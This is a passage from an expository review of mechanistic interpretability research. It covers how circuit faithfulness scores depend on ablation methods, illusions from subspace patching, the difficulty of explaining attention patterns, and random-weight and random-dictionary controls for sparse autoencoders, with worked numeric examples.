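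Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers write partly opposing vectors to the residual stream. The average cosine between these vectors was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later one cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. The average hides large differences between directions, since a layer almost completely cancels its predecessor along some and reinforces it along others. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly.

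They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. This interpretation is less certain than the cancellation itself. The cancellation is enough to make direct effects misleading, because a layer can appear to contribute something that the next layer immediately removes. The pattern is common in newer models but absent from GPT-2, the model behind the best-known circuit, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from GPT-2.

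### The same circuit, different scores

Even without self-repair, the 87% partly reflects how Wang and colleagues switched off the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven influential circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then rescored the name-copying circuit with small changes to the procedure.

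Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Ablating connections also matches the original hypothesis better, because Wang and colleagues had specified which heads connect to which, and at which tokens. But the median score was then well over 100%, so the circuit's output favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model's did. The omitted parts must on balance narrow that margin. Scores were lower when activations were replaced with those from another prompt instead of an average, and when ablation was applied at every token position.

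Even the order of averaging and dividing changes a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives a faithfulness of 2/2.5 = 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they computed the percentages first. Scores also varied enormously between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Such scores can arise when the full model's logit difference between the names is close to zero, because that difference is the denominator. But even the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

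There is often no correct ablation method, because the ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection is part of the circuit only under zeroing. An earlier evaluation compared three circuit-finding algorithms, all based on swapping, with a reference circuit based on zeroing, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a reference based on swapping, versions of all three that worked on individual connections recovered it perfectly.

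In GPT-2, setting activations to zero identifies the components that make the model produce a name at all, as well as those that determine which name. Replacing activations with their average over similar prompts identifies only the second group. Both methods are reasonable, but a circuit found with one will look incomplete or too large when judged by the other.

### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

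- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remainder should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from an irrelevant path that the researchers added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

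| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (small model) | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation (small model) | fail | fail | pass |
| Name copying (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit doing 1% worse than the model on every prompt would fail, although most researchers would be very happy with it. The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name-copying circuit, and about half of those in the circuit that handles years, with little effect on faithfulness.

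The circuits are still far from arbitrary. Both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so not just any large piece of the network would do. Beating random circuits of that size is easier than it sounds, though, because they can easily leave out something essential. If a task needs 50 particular connections and each has a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit contains all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

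One result casts doubt on knockout experiments. When Shi and colleagues knocked out components by replacing their activations with those from altered prompts, knocking out the name-copying circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. Presumably, replacing everything just produces the model's normal response to the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts in a way that never occurs in normal use. The pattern disappeared when they set activations to zero instead.

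### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Researchers can patch a single direction inside a component to locate a feature more precisely. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can itself create a pathway that researchers then mistake for one the model already used.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0. We run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activation from x = 5 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1) and the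 output is 2×2 + 1 = 5.

The output changes exactly as if the direction stored x. But the difference between the inputs came from a unit that has no effect on the output, and the patch changed the output through a unit that is inactive in every ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They took pairs of name-copying prompts that differed only in which name came first, and trained a direction so that patching along it would push the model towards the wrong name. They did this in the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP lies between the heads that send the position signal and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had not found that it contributed much. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the patched model scored the wrong name higher than the correct one.

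| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the whole activation did not shift the output the intended way. The whole-activation patch copies a state that the model produces, in which the dormant direction keeps its usual value. The single-direction patch produces a state that never occurs naturally. This can easily happen in an MLP because its 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. The direction in the residual stream passed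 the same check, and Makelov and colleagues accept that it carries the position signal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check would reject good explanations too. In the toy network, the third unit is the obvious carrier of x, with direction (0, 0, 1). Subtracting its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even the right direction would count as an illusion under this check.

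That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally starts with rescaling it to length 1, which makes the output 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy example is therefore too small to show whether the check distinguishes good directions from bad ones.

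Wu and colleagues' broader argument is stronger. Activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part, and they see the supposed illusions as facts about how networks represent things. They also consider flipping only 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the position signal, so moving the preference almost halfway with one of them is substantial. Makelov and colleagues grant that the MLP might contain two signals that cancel in ordinary runs. But they think this would mean nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair, which they find implausible. The whole-activation patch seems to me the most relevant result for a claim about how GPT-2 ordinarily picks a name.

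### When several explanations fit

Suppose a small network computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, a and b, using four hidden neurons that detect "a or b", "a and b", "a but not b" and "b but not a". The output subtracts half the value of the "a and b" neuron from half the sum of the other three, and switches on if the result exceeds 1/4. If we keep only the neurons for "a or b" and "a and b", the result is 1/2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the network still gives every answer correctly. The same is true if we keep only the other pair. Removing either neuron from either pair would make some answers wrong. The first pair is a circuit that computes "at least one, but not both", while the second computes "a alone or b alone".

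The completeness test would show that this network contains both circuits, so a researcher could report them together. Other ambiguities are harder to resolve. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions like this one and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of it. This result doesn't depend on an unusually powerful tool, unlike the earlier one about unrestricted non-linear maps.

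It is unclear how this carries over to language models. They have far more candidate circuits, but language tasks also provide many more inputs that could expose wrong explanations. Méloux and colleagues cite proposals that an explanation should satisfy several complementary criteria, which would at least rule out some candidates.

### The signal that depended on "and"

A circuit analysis can identify the right heads and still describe them wrongly. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers receive a signal about the position of the repeated name, but didn't establish what "position" means. To find out, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse dictionaries on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers. In layer 5, three latents had a notable effect on the answer when ablated. All three fire on repeated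 names, but they differ in whether the name first occurred before or after the word "and".

They checked this without the dictionaries. They changed the names, added text at the start and inserted more text between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". They then patched the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention from these altered prompts into the originals. This preserved about 93% of the logit difference, relative to setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", patching preserved about 43%. The model was therefore mostly tracking which side of "and" the name was on, although the 43% suggests that it also used other cues.

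If every test prompt joins two names with "and", then "the first name" and "the name before *and*" always refer to the same word. No faithfulness score on those prompts can distinguish the two descriptions, however good the ablation method is. The dictionaries were useful because they pointed to an alternative that nobody had thought to test. But the dictionaries for several other layers damaged the model's performance on the task too much for Kissane and colleagues to trace the whole circuit with them.

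### Smaller parts than heads

Kissane and colleagues inspected the latents most closely associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. A list of heads is therefore a coarse description even when it is correct. One response is to decompose the weights instead of the activations, so that each unit of a circuit is a part of the network's computation.

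Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this for the weights that determine where a head attends. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix Ω exactly as a sum of simple pieces:

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction uₖ at the token that is attending and one direction vₖ at the token it attends to, with strength σₖ. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 pieces. For a given prompt, Franco and colleagues find which earlier components write along these directions, then remove those contributions one at a time until the head no longer attends to the token. Because the removals accumulate, the circuit includes both of two redundant contributions, which ablating each separately would have missed. The method also traces an ordinary run of the model, so backup heads that did nothing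 in that run don't distort the result.

The resulting circuits differ between prompts for the same task. They depend strongly on which name comes first in GPT-2 small, and more on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components but often passed different signals between them. One circuit averaged over all prompts would blur these differences, which may help explain why the standard circuit fits individual prompts unevenly.

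Signals were harder to interpret in Gemma-2 2B than in two smaller models. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal and counted the signal as interpretable if the description matched strongly activating text more reliably than random text. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Singular directions are convenient, but the network may not use them as its own units. The u's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's, so if a head responds to several features with overlapping directions, the decomposition has to mix them. Researchers have also tried to split all of a network's weights into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. The decomposition that Linsefors cites against superposition in MLPs is one example. Such a part can span several heads or layers,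 so it could represent a computation that no single component performs. But researchers still have to decide which parts matter for an input, and if they test this by removing one part at a time, redundant parts will look unimportant, just as redundant heads do.

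## Why is it hard to explain where attention looks?

An attention head, such as a name mover, has two separate jobs: it uses queries and keys to choose where to read, and values to determine what to copy. Let h_i be the residual stream at the position where the head writes, and h_j the residual stream at a position it could read from. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the head computes

s_ij = h_iᵀ W_QK h_j / √d

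A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_t exp(s_it)

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV h_j

The score s_ij measures how well the query at i matches the key at j. W_QK is the product of the head's query and key matrices, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax on the second line turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. W_OV combines the value and output matrices and determines what the head copies from each position.

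Once we know the attention weights, we can easily trace what attention copies from each position, because the output is a weighted sum. The weights are harder to explain because each score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, and the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all positions.

### A hundred terms for one score

Suppose a dictionary describes h_i with ten active latents, with strengths f_a and directions u_a, and h_j with ten others, with strengths g_b and directions v_b. The score is then

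s_ij = (1/√d) Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (u_aᵀ W_QK v_b)

For one head and one pair of positions, this sum has 10 × 10 = 100 terms. Each side also has a bias and a reconstruction error, so the total is 12 × 12 = 144. If the head can attend to 100 positions, there are 14,400 terms.

Because the terms are products, a latent has no fixed effect on the attention score. A latent for "Mary" at position j may raise the score for one query, lower it for another and leave it unchanged for a third.

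Sometimes a few terms dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses a dictionary that covers several layers, gives an example in which one pair of latents interacts much more strongly than any other. It also splits each query and key into an average part and a token-specific part. The product of the average query and the token-specific part of the key shows which tokens the head favours regardless of the query.

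### Every position competes

Suppose a head gives three positions scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the third score rises to 4, the weights become 11%, 4% and 84%. The first position loses most of its attention even though none of the terms in its score changed, so a list of those terms can't explain the loss.

A head can use this competition to follow a rule such as "read A if it is present, otherwise read B" by giving A higher scores than B. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that studying one pair of positions at a time can't reveal such rules, but they don't know how often heads use them.

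A large term in the scores can also have no effect on the attention weights. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, so any term that is equal at every position cancels. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) uses this to simplify the scores in an image model. After the constant part cancels, one part depends on where each image patch is, and the remainder depends partly on what the image contains. Changing the query affects both, so swapping queries can't show that the position part alone caused the shift in attention.

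### What frozen attention leaves out

The attribution graphs described earlier avoid these difficulties by recording the attention weights from one run and holding them fixed. A graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why the head read from that position. It also doesn't show which heads carried the information, because each edge sums the contributions of all heads. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this made the graphs useless for many prompts.

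In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended and given 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers "B", and the graph has a direct edge from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer. A model that always picked the middle option could produce the same edge. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to B rather than A or C, because it treats the attention pattern as given.

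In another example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph traces the answer back to fairly generic latents on the word "banana", so it is unclear why the answers differ. The difference turned out to be in which attention heads read from "banana", which the graph doesn't record.

Freezing attention does less harm when the main question is which concepts the model combines. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) built attribution graphs with frozen attention for Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They grouped the latents by concept, then suppressed one state's groups and amplified another's while letting attention respond normally. The model named the new state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, compared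 with 0.7% for random latents. They searched for the best setting for each swap and ran a similar search for the random latents. On a task about painters' first names, only 18.9% of swaps worked.

The same gap exists outside language models. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted attribution graphs to image generators and also fixed the attention weights at their recorded values.

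### One operation in several heads

Even with a full explanation of each head's scores, the head may be the wrong unit to explain. Imagine that a layer has to copy a property p from the previous token and a property r from the token before that. It has two heads, which both spread their attention over the two tokens:

| | Attention to previous token | Attention to the one before | Strength of copying p | Strength of copying r |
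|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The amount of p that arrives from the previous token is 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1, and the amount from the token before that is 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0. For r, the amounts are reversed, with 0 from the previous token and 1 from the token before that. Together the heads do exactly what the task requires, but each head alone appears to copy a mixture of both properties from both tokens.

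*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found this kind of sharing in trained transformers. The training sequences came from several independent processes, so the correct computation was known in advance. Although the network represented the processes in perpendicular subspaces, it did not give each process its own heads. Some heads specialised, but others combined to handle one process or contributed to several. Training constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions, which leaves many ways to divide the computation among them. Combining each head's attention pattern with what the head copies, then adding up the results, still recovered the correct computation.

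Researchers often call any such sharing attention superposition. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, prefer to keep the term for layers that perform more operations than the number of heads they use. The two heads in the table perform two operations, so different weights could have given each operation its own head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial case from Anthropic in which two heads perform five operations, so giving each operation its own head would be impossible.

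The evidence that real language models spread attention operations over several heads is mostly indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary on an 18-layer model in which each feature could move between positions through any mixture of a layer's heads. Restricting each feature to a single head made the features harder to interpret, and the dictionary typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Any restriction makes a dictionary somewhat worse, but a gap this large suggests that many operations use several heads. In their own decomposition, He and colleagues found that about 25% of the units were spread over several heads.

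However, Luger and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier Anthropic study, are looking for a behaviour in a real language model that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when several are considered together. They wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example. The heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines don't qualify, because each is interpretable by itself.

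Bushnaq and colleagues come closest. They applied a weight decomposition of the kind described earlier, whose components can span several heads, to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They found one query component and one key component that together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query component sharply reduced this attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. Removing only the pair's contribution to the attention scores also sharply reduced it on individual prompts. This is good evidence that the heads share one operation. However, attention to the previous token is easy to recognise in each head alone, so it isn't the difficult case that Luger and colleagues want.

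When behaviors share attention heads, a simple representation can also come from a complicated computation. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three kinds of sycophancy in a language model. The kind with the most compact representation in the residual stream depended only on attention heads that the other kinds also used.

### One head with several jobs

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for browsing what a head does across ordinary text, and used it to re-examine a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to line width. The head attends from one line break to an earlier one, but it also attends from the end of a split word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. These three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at, and the head's queries, keys and outputs formed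 a separate cluster for each.

A head can have several jobs without superposition. Later layers need other neurons to tell a neuron's meanings apart, because the neuron always writes along the same direction. But a head can write in many directions, so later layers can tell which job it is doing from its output alone. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head works that way.

In another head, the attended tokens themselves were misleading, because the head tends to attend from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's weights produce this pattern by making a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities,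 with an average cosine of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere.

But in a passage about Zambia, the same head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A researcher who looked only at the words could not have understood this connection.

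### Tracing scores back to latents

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to include the choice of position. They write each head's score as a sum over pairs of latents, as above, and list the largest terms. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge, to find out which heads' scores need explaining. If a latent at position j has activation a_s and direction v_s, and a latent at position i in the next layer has activation a_t and direction v_t, one head's contribution to the edge is

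a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) A_ij

Tracing how attention heads carry information between latents only works if there are latents at every layer. Suppose two latents in a model like GPT-2 small have five attention layers between them. At each layer, information can pass through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, which gives 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, so that every edge crosses only one attention layer. However, the links through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so an explanation may apply only to the prompt it came from.

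In the multiple-choice example, the important heads matched "correct answer" latents on option B with end-of-prompt latents that signal an upcoming answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" latents on B and adding them to another option shifted the model's choice. The method explains why the model attended to B, but not how it determined that 1945 was right, because error nodes hid most of that earlier computation.

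For the banana question, Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they don't. They had expected the model to recall the fruit's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Suppressing a "yellow" latent and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads respond differently to 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23, so they seem to check for consistency more generally.

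A third prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that copy the name work partly by matching latents for names of aunts and uncles. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to remove these latents from the keys of 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, removing the latents from fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that the other heads compensate when they aren't frozen, like the backup heads in the name-copying circuit.

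The method has other gaps besides the error nodes. It calculates scores for every position, but a researcher must find by hand the competing positions that affected the outcome. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which affects the scores in a way that residual stream latents don't capture.

Explanations of single prompts can also suggest a rule that is too broad. For the head that joins the parts of a year, the pairs of latents suggested that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, and they don't explain why. On ordinary text, they found no multiple-choice questions among the multiple-choice head's strongest examples. This head seems to pick out whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant, including sentiment labels and speakers in a dialogue. Their best guess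 is that this is one general job, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

### Replacing heads with simpler ones

Another approach is to train a more readable substitute for the whole attention layer. He et al. developed one called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, while its Lorsa replacement has about 32,000. Only the 128 most active Lorsa heads contribute at any token, and each head writes along a single direction. In automated tests on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder latents.

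Some Lorsa heads divide up work in a readable way. For the prompt "36+62=", three heads respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

Lorsa simplifies what attention heads copy much more than what determines where they attend. In Llama, each group of 128 Lorsa heads shares one query-key circuit with as many dimensions as an original head's. Performance dropped when He and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from query features that each interact with only one key feature, but they couldn't match the original patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. Faulty training could explain both failures, but they could also mean that where a head attends depends on many dimensions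 at once.

Luger and colleagues argue that making each output a single direction splits broad operations, such as repeating an earlier sequence, into many narrow ones. Lorsa does have separate heads for repeating last names, abbreviations and Italian text. These heads could perform different operations or parts of the same one.

The weight components of Bushnaq and colleagues simplify the explanation of how attention chooses a position. The layer they studied has 15 active query components and 48 active key components, so at most 720 pairs account for nearly all its scores on any prompt. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applied a related method to the name-copying circuit. Editing two components completely removed one head's attention from the second "John" to the word after the first "John". But the components stood for "names" and "a token that follows a name", so they don't explain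 how the head finds the word after "John" rather than the one after "Mary".

### Testing for a chosen feature

When researchers already have a guess about what a head matches, they can test it more directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect pairs of queries and keys that agree on some feature and pairs that don't, and compute

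ΔC = E[q kᵀ | agree] − E[q kᵀ | disagree]

where q and k are the query and key vectors. If the two sets differ only in that feature, everything else cancels. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and in the keys.

Researchers first trained a single attention head to match two hidden variables whose true dimensions they knew. The method recovered both variables' dimensions when the head had room for them. When it didn't, the head stored the variables in overlapping directions and the method gave wrong answers. So superposition can occur inside one head as well as across several.

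Lee and colleagues studied attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that pick out the list items in a requested category, such as fruit. Each of five categories needed only one direction. Swapping the parts of two items' keys that lie in the five-dimensional space spanned by these directions moved much more attention from one item to the other than swapping along random directions did, but it didn't move all of it.

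They also gave the model lists of objects in boxes and asked which box held the jam. Some heads used both the word "jam" and its place in the list. Exchanging both kinds of information moved most of the attention but left part of the scores unexplained. The method can at least measure how large that part is. But like a probe, it requires the researcher to name the feature in advance, so it won't find features nobody has thought of.

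### Retraining the model to attend less

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes the model so that it has fewer attention connections to explain. The method adds a gate to every connection between two positions. Each gate is either open or closed, and is more likely to be open the better the query matches the key. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit.

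A sparse version of GPT-2 uses only 0.22% of the model's attention connections, far fewer than one per token in each head, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. A sparse version of OLMo-7B uses 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

The explanations were much smaller for the sparse model. On a task where GPT-2 copies a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's behaviour, compared with 61 in the original. Draye and colleagues also built attribution graphs for both versions. Accounting for 90% of the influence along an average edge took 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Calculating these contributions took minutes instead of hours.

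Having fewer connections makes it easier to investigate why each one exists, though it doesn't explain them. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five connections in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small". The original model needed more than 40 heads to carry the same share. Draye and colleagues traced the queries of those five connections mainly to latents for words in quotation marks or brackets, and the keys to latents for "opposite" and "large".

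These explanations apply to the retrained model. Its loss is close to the original's, but the training favoured reorganising its computation, so the original GPT-2 may compute the opposite of "large" in another way. A developer could avoid this problem by deploying the sparse version. However, Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on passages of only 64 tokens and OLMo on passages of 512, and it isn't clear how sparse attention could become in a model that has to find information in much longer documents.

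## When would a random network produce an equally convincing explanation?

Some explanations look convincing only because the test is easy to pass. In the experiment described earlier from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021), the coordinates look meaningful if we compare their 80% with the 14% for random sentences, but not if we compare it with the 82% for random directions.

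A likely reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The sentences at the far end differ from one dataset to another, and the annotations often changed dramatically between datasets. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across four datasets. Coordinates had a slight advantage over random directions. Annotators disagreed about whether 8% of coordinates were meaningful, compared with 18% of random directions. The survey also reports signs that some directions in BERT keep a consistent meaning.

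### What to randomise

Comparing the coordinates with random sentences tests a different claim from comparing them with random directions. Each of the other controls researchers use also tests its own claim.

| What the researcher randomises | If the control scores as well, the score is no evidence that... |
|---|---|
| The direction under study | this direction is special |
| All the network's weights | training produced the pattern |
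| The weights of the layers, but not the token vectors | the layers computed the pattern |
| The dictionary's directions | the dictionary found the right directions |
| The labels | the network organises its activations by the property |

The control tasks for probes described earlier belong in the last row.

### Random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trains TopK dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies have the weights from before training, others have noise with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and a third group has this noise everywhere except in the token vectors. A further control gives the trained model a new random vector at every token, so that its activations contain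 no information about the text.

Scoring a latent took two steps. A language model first described the latent from the passages that activated it most. Then, in a separate prompt, a language model used the description to judge which marked tokens had actually activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise-input control scored close to chance. Reconstruction metrics were also broadly similar for trained and random weights.

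This is less strange than it sounds, because a random network still computes a function of its input. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of the token's properties and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same sparse list, so a dictionary can still find structure in the activations. Each word therefore produces a recognisable pattern, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Random layers may also make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations in toy models but don't say which matters more.

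Trained and random networks differed in how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. The measure of spread is entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it falls equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents there represent more abstract things. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy separates trained from random networks when their description scores are equally high, but high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the noise-input control had it too.

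The description scores also separate trained from random networks better in some settings than in others. The gap was wider for the smaller Pythia models, and an earlier study of a one-layer transformer found a clear gap. The dictionaries for the chess model also recovered much more from trained weights than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its words are rare and already meaningful, so a network can preserve a lot of interpretable structure without learning anything. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that dictionaries find more in trained models than in random ones.

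### Frozen dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary. In one control, they fixed the directions that the latents write at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each latent fires, except for its threshold. In the third, called soft-frozen, they let each written direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

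The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents per token. The latents come from a BatchTopK design, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number at each token. Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent. In the editing test, the experimenters swap latents between, for example, Paris and Tokyo, and check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

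| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.728 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.554 |
| Frozen firing weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report automated interpretability scores of 0.87 for their controls and 0.90 for trained dictionaries, where guessing gives 0.5. They conclude that the standard scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

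That conclusion seems right, but the controls are less random than they sound. No single control matches the trained dictionary on every measure. Soft-frozen directions do well on editing, while fully frozen ones come closest on detection. The interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, and the control that closely matched the trained dictionary on this score was free to learn when its latents fire. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the weights that determine firing, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

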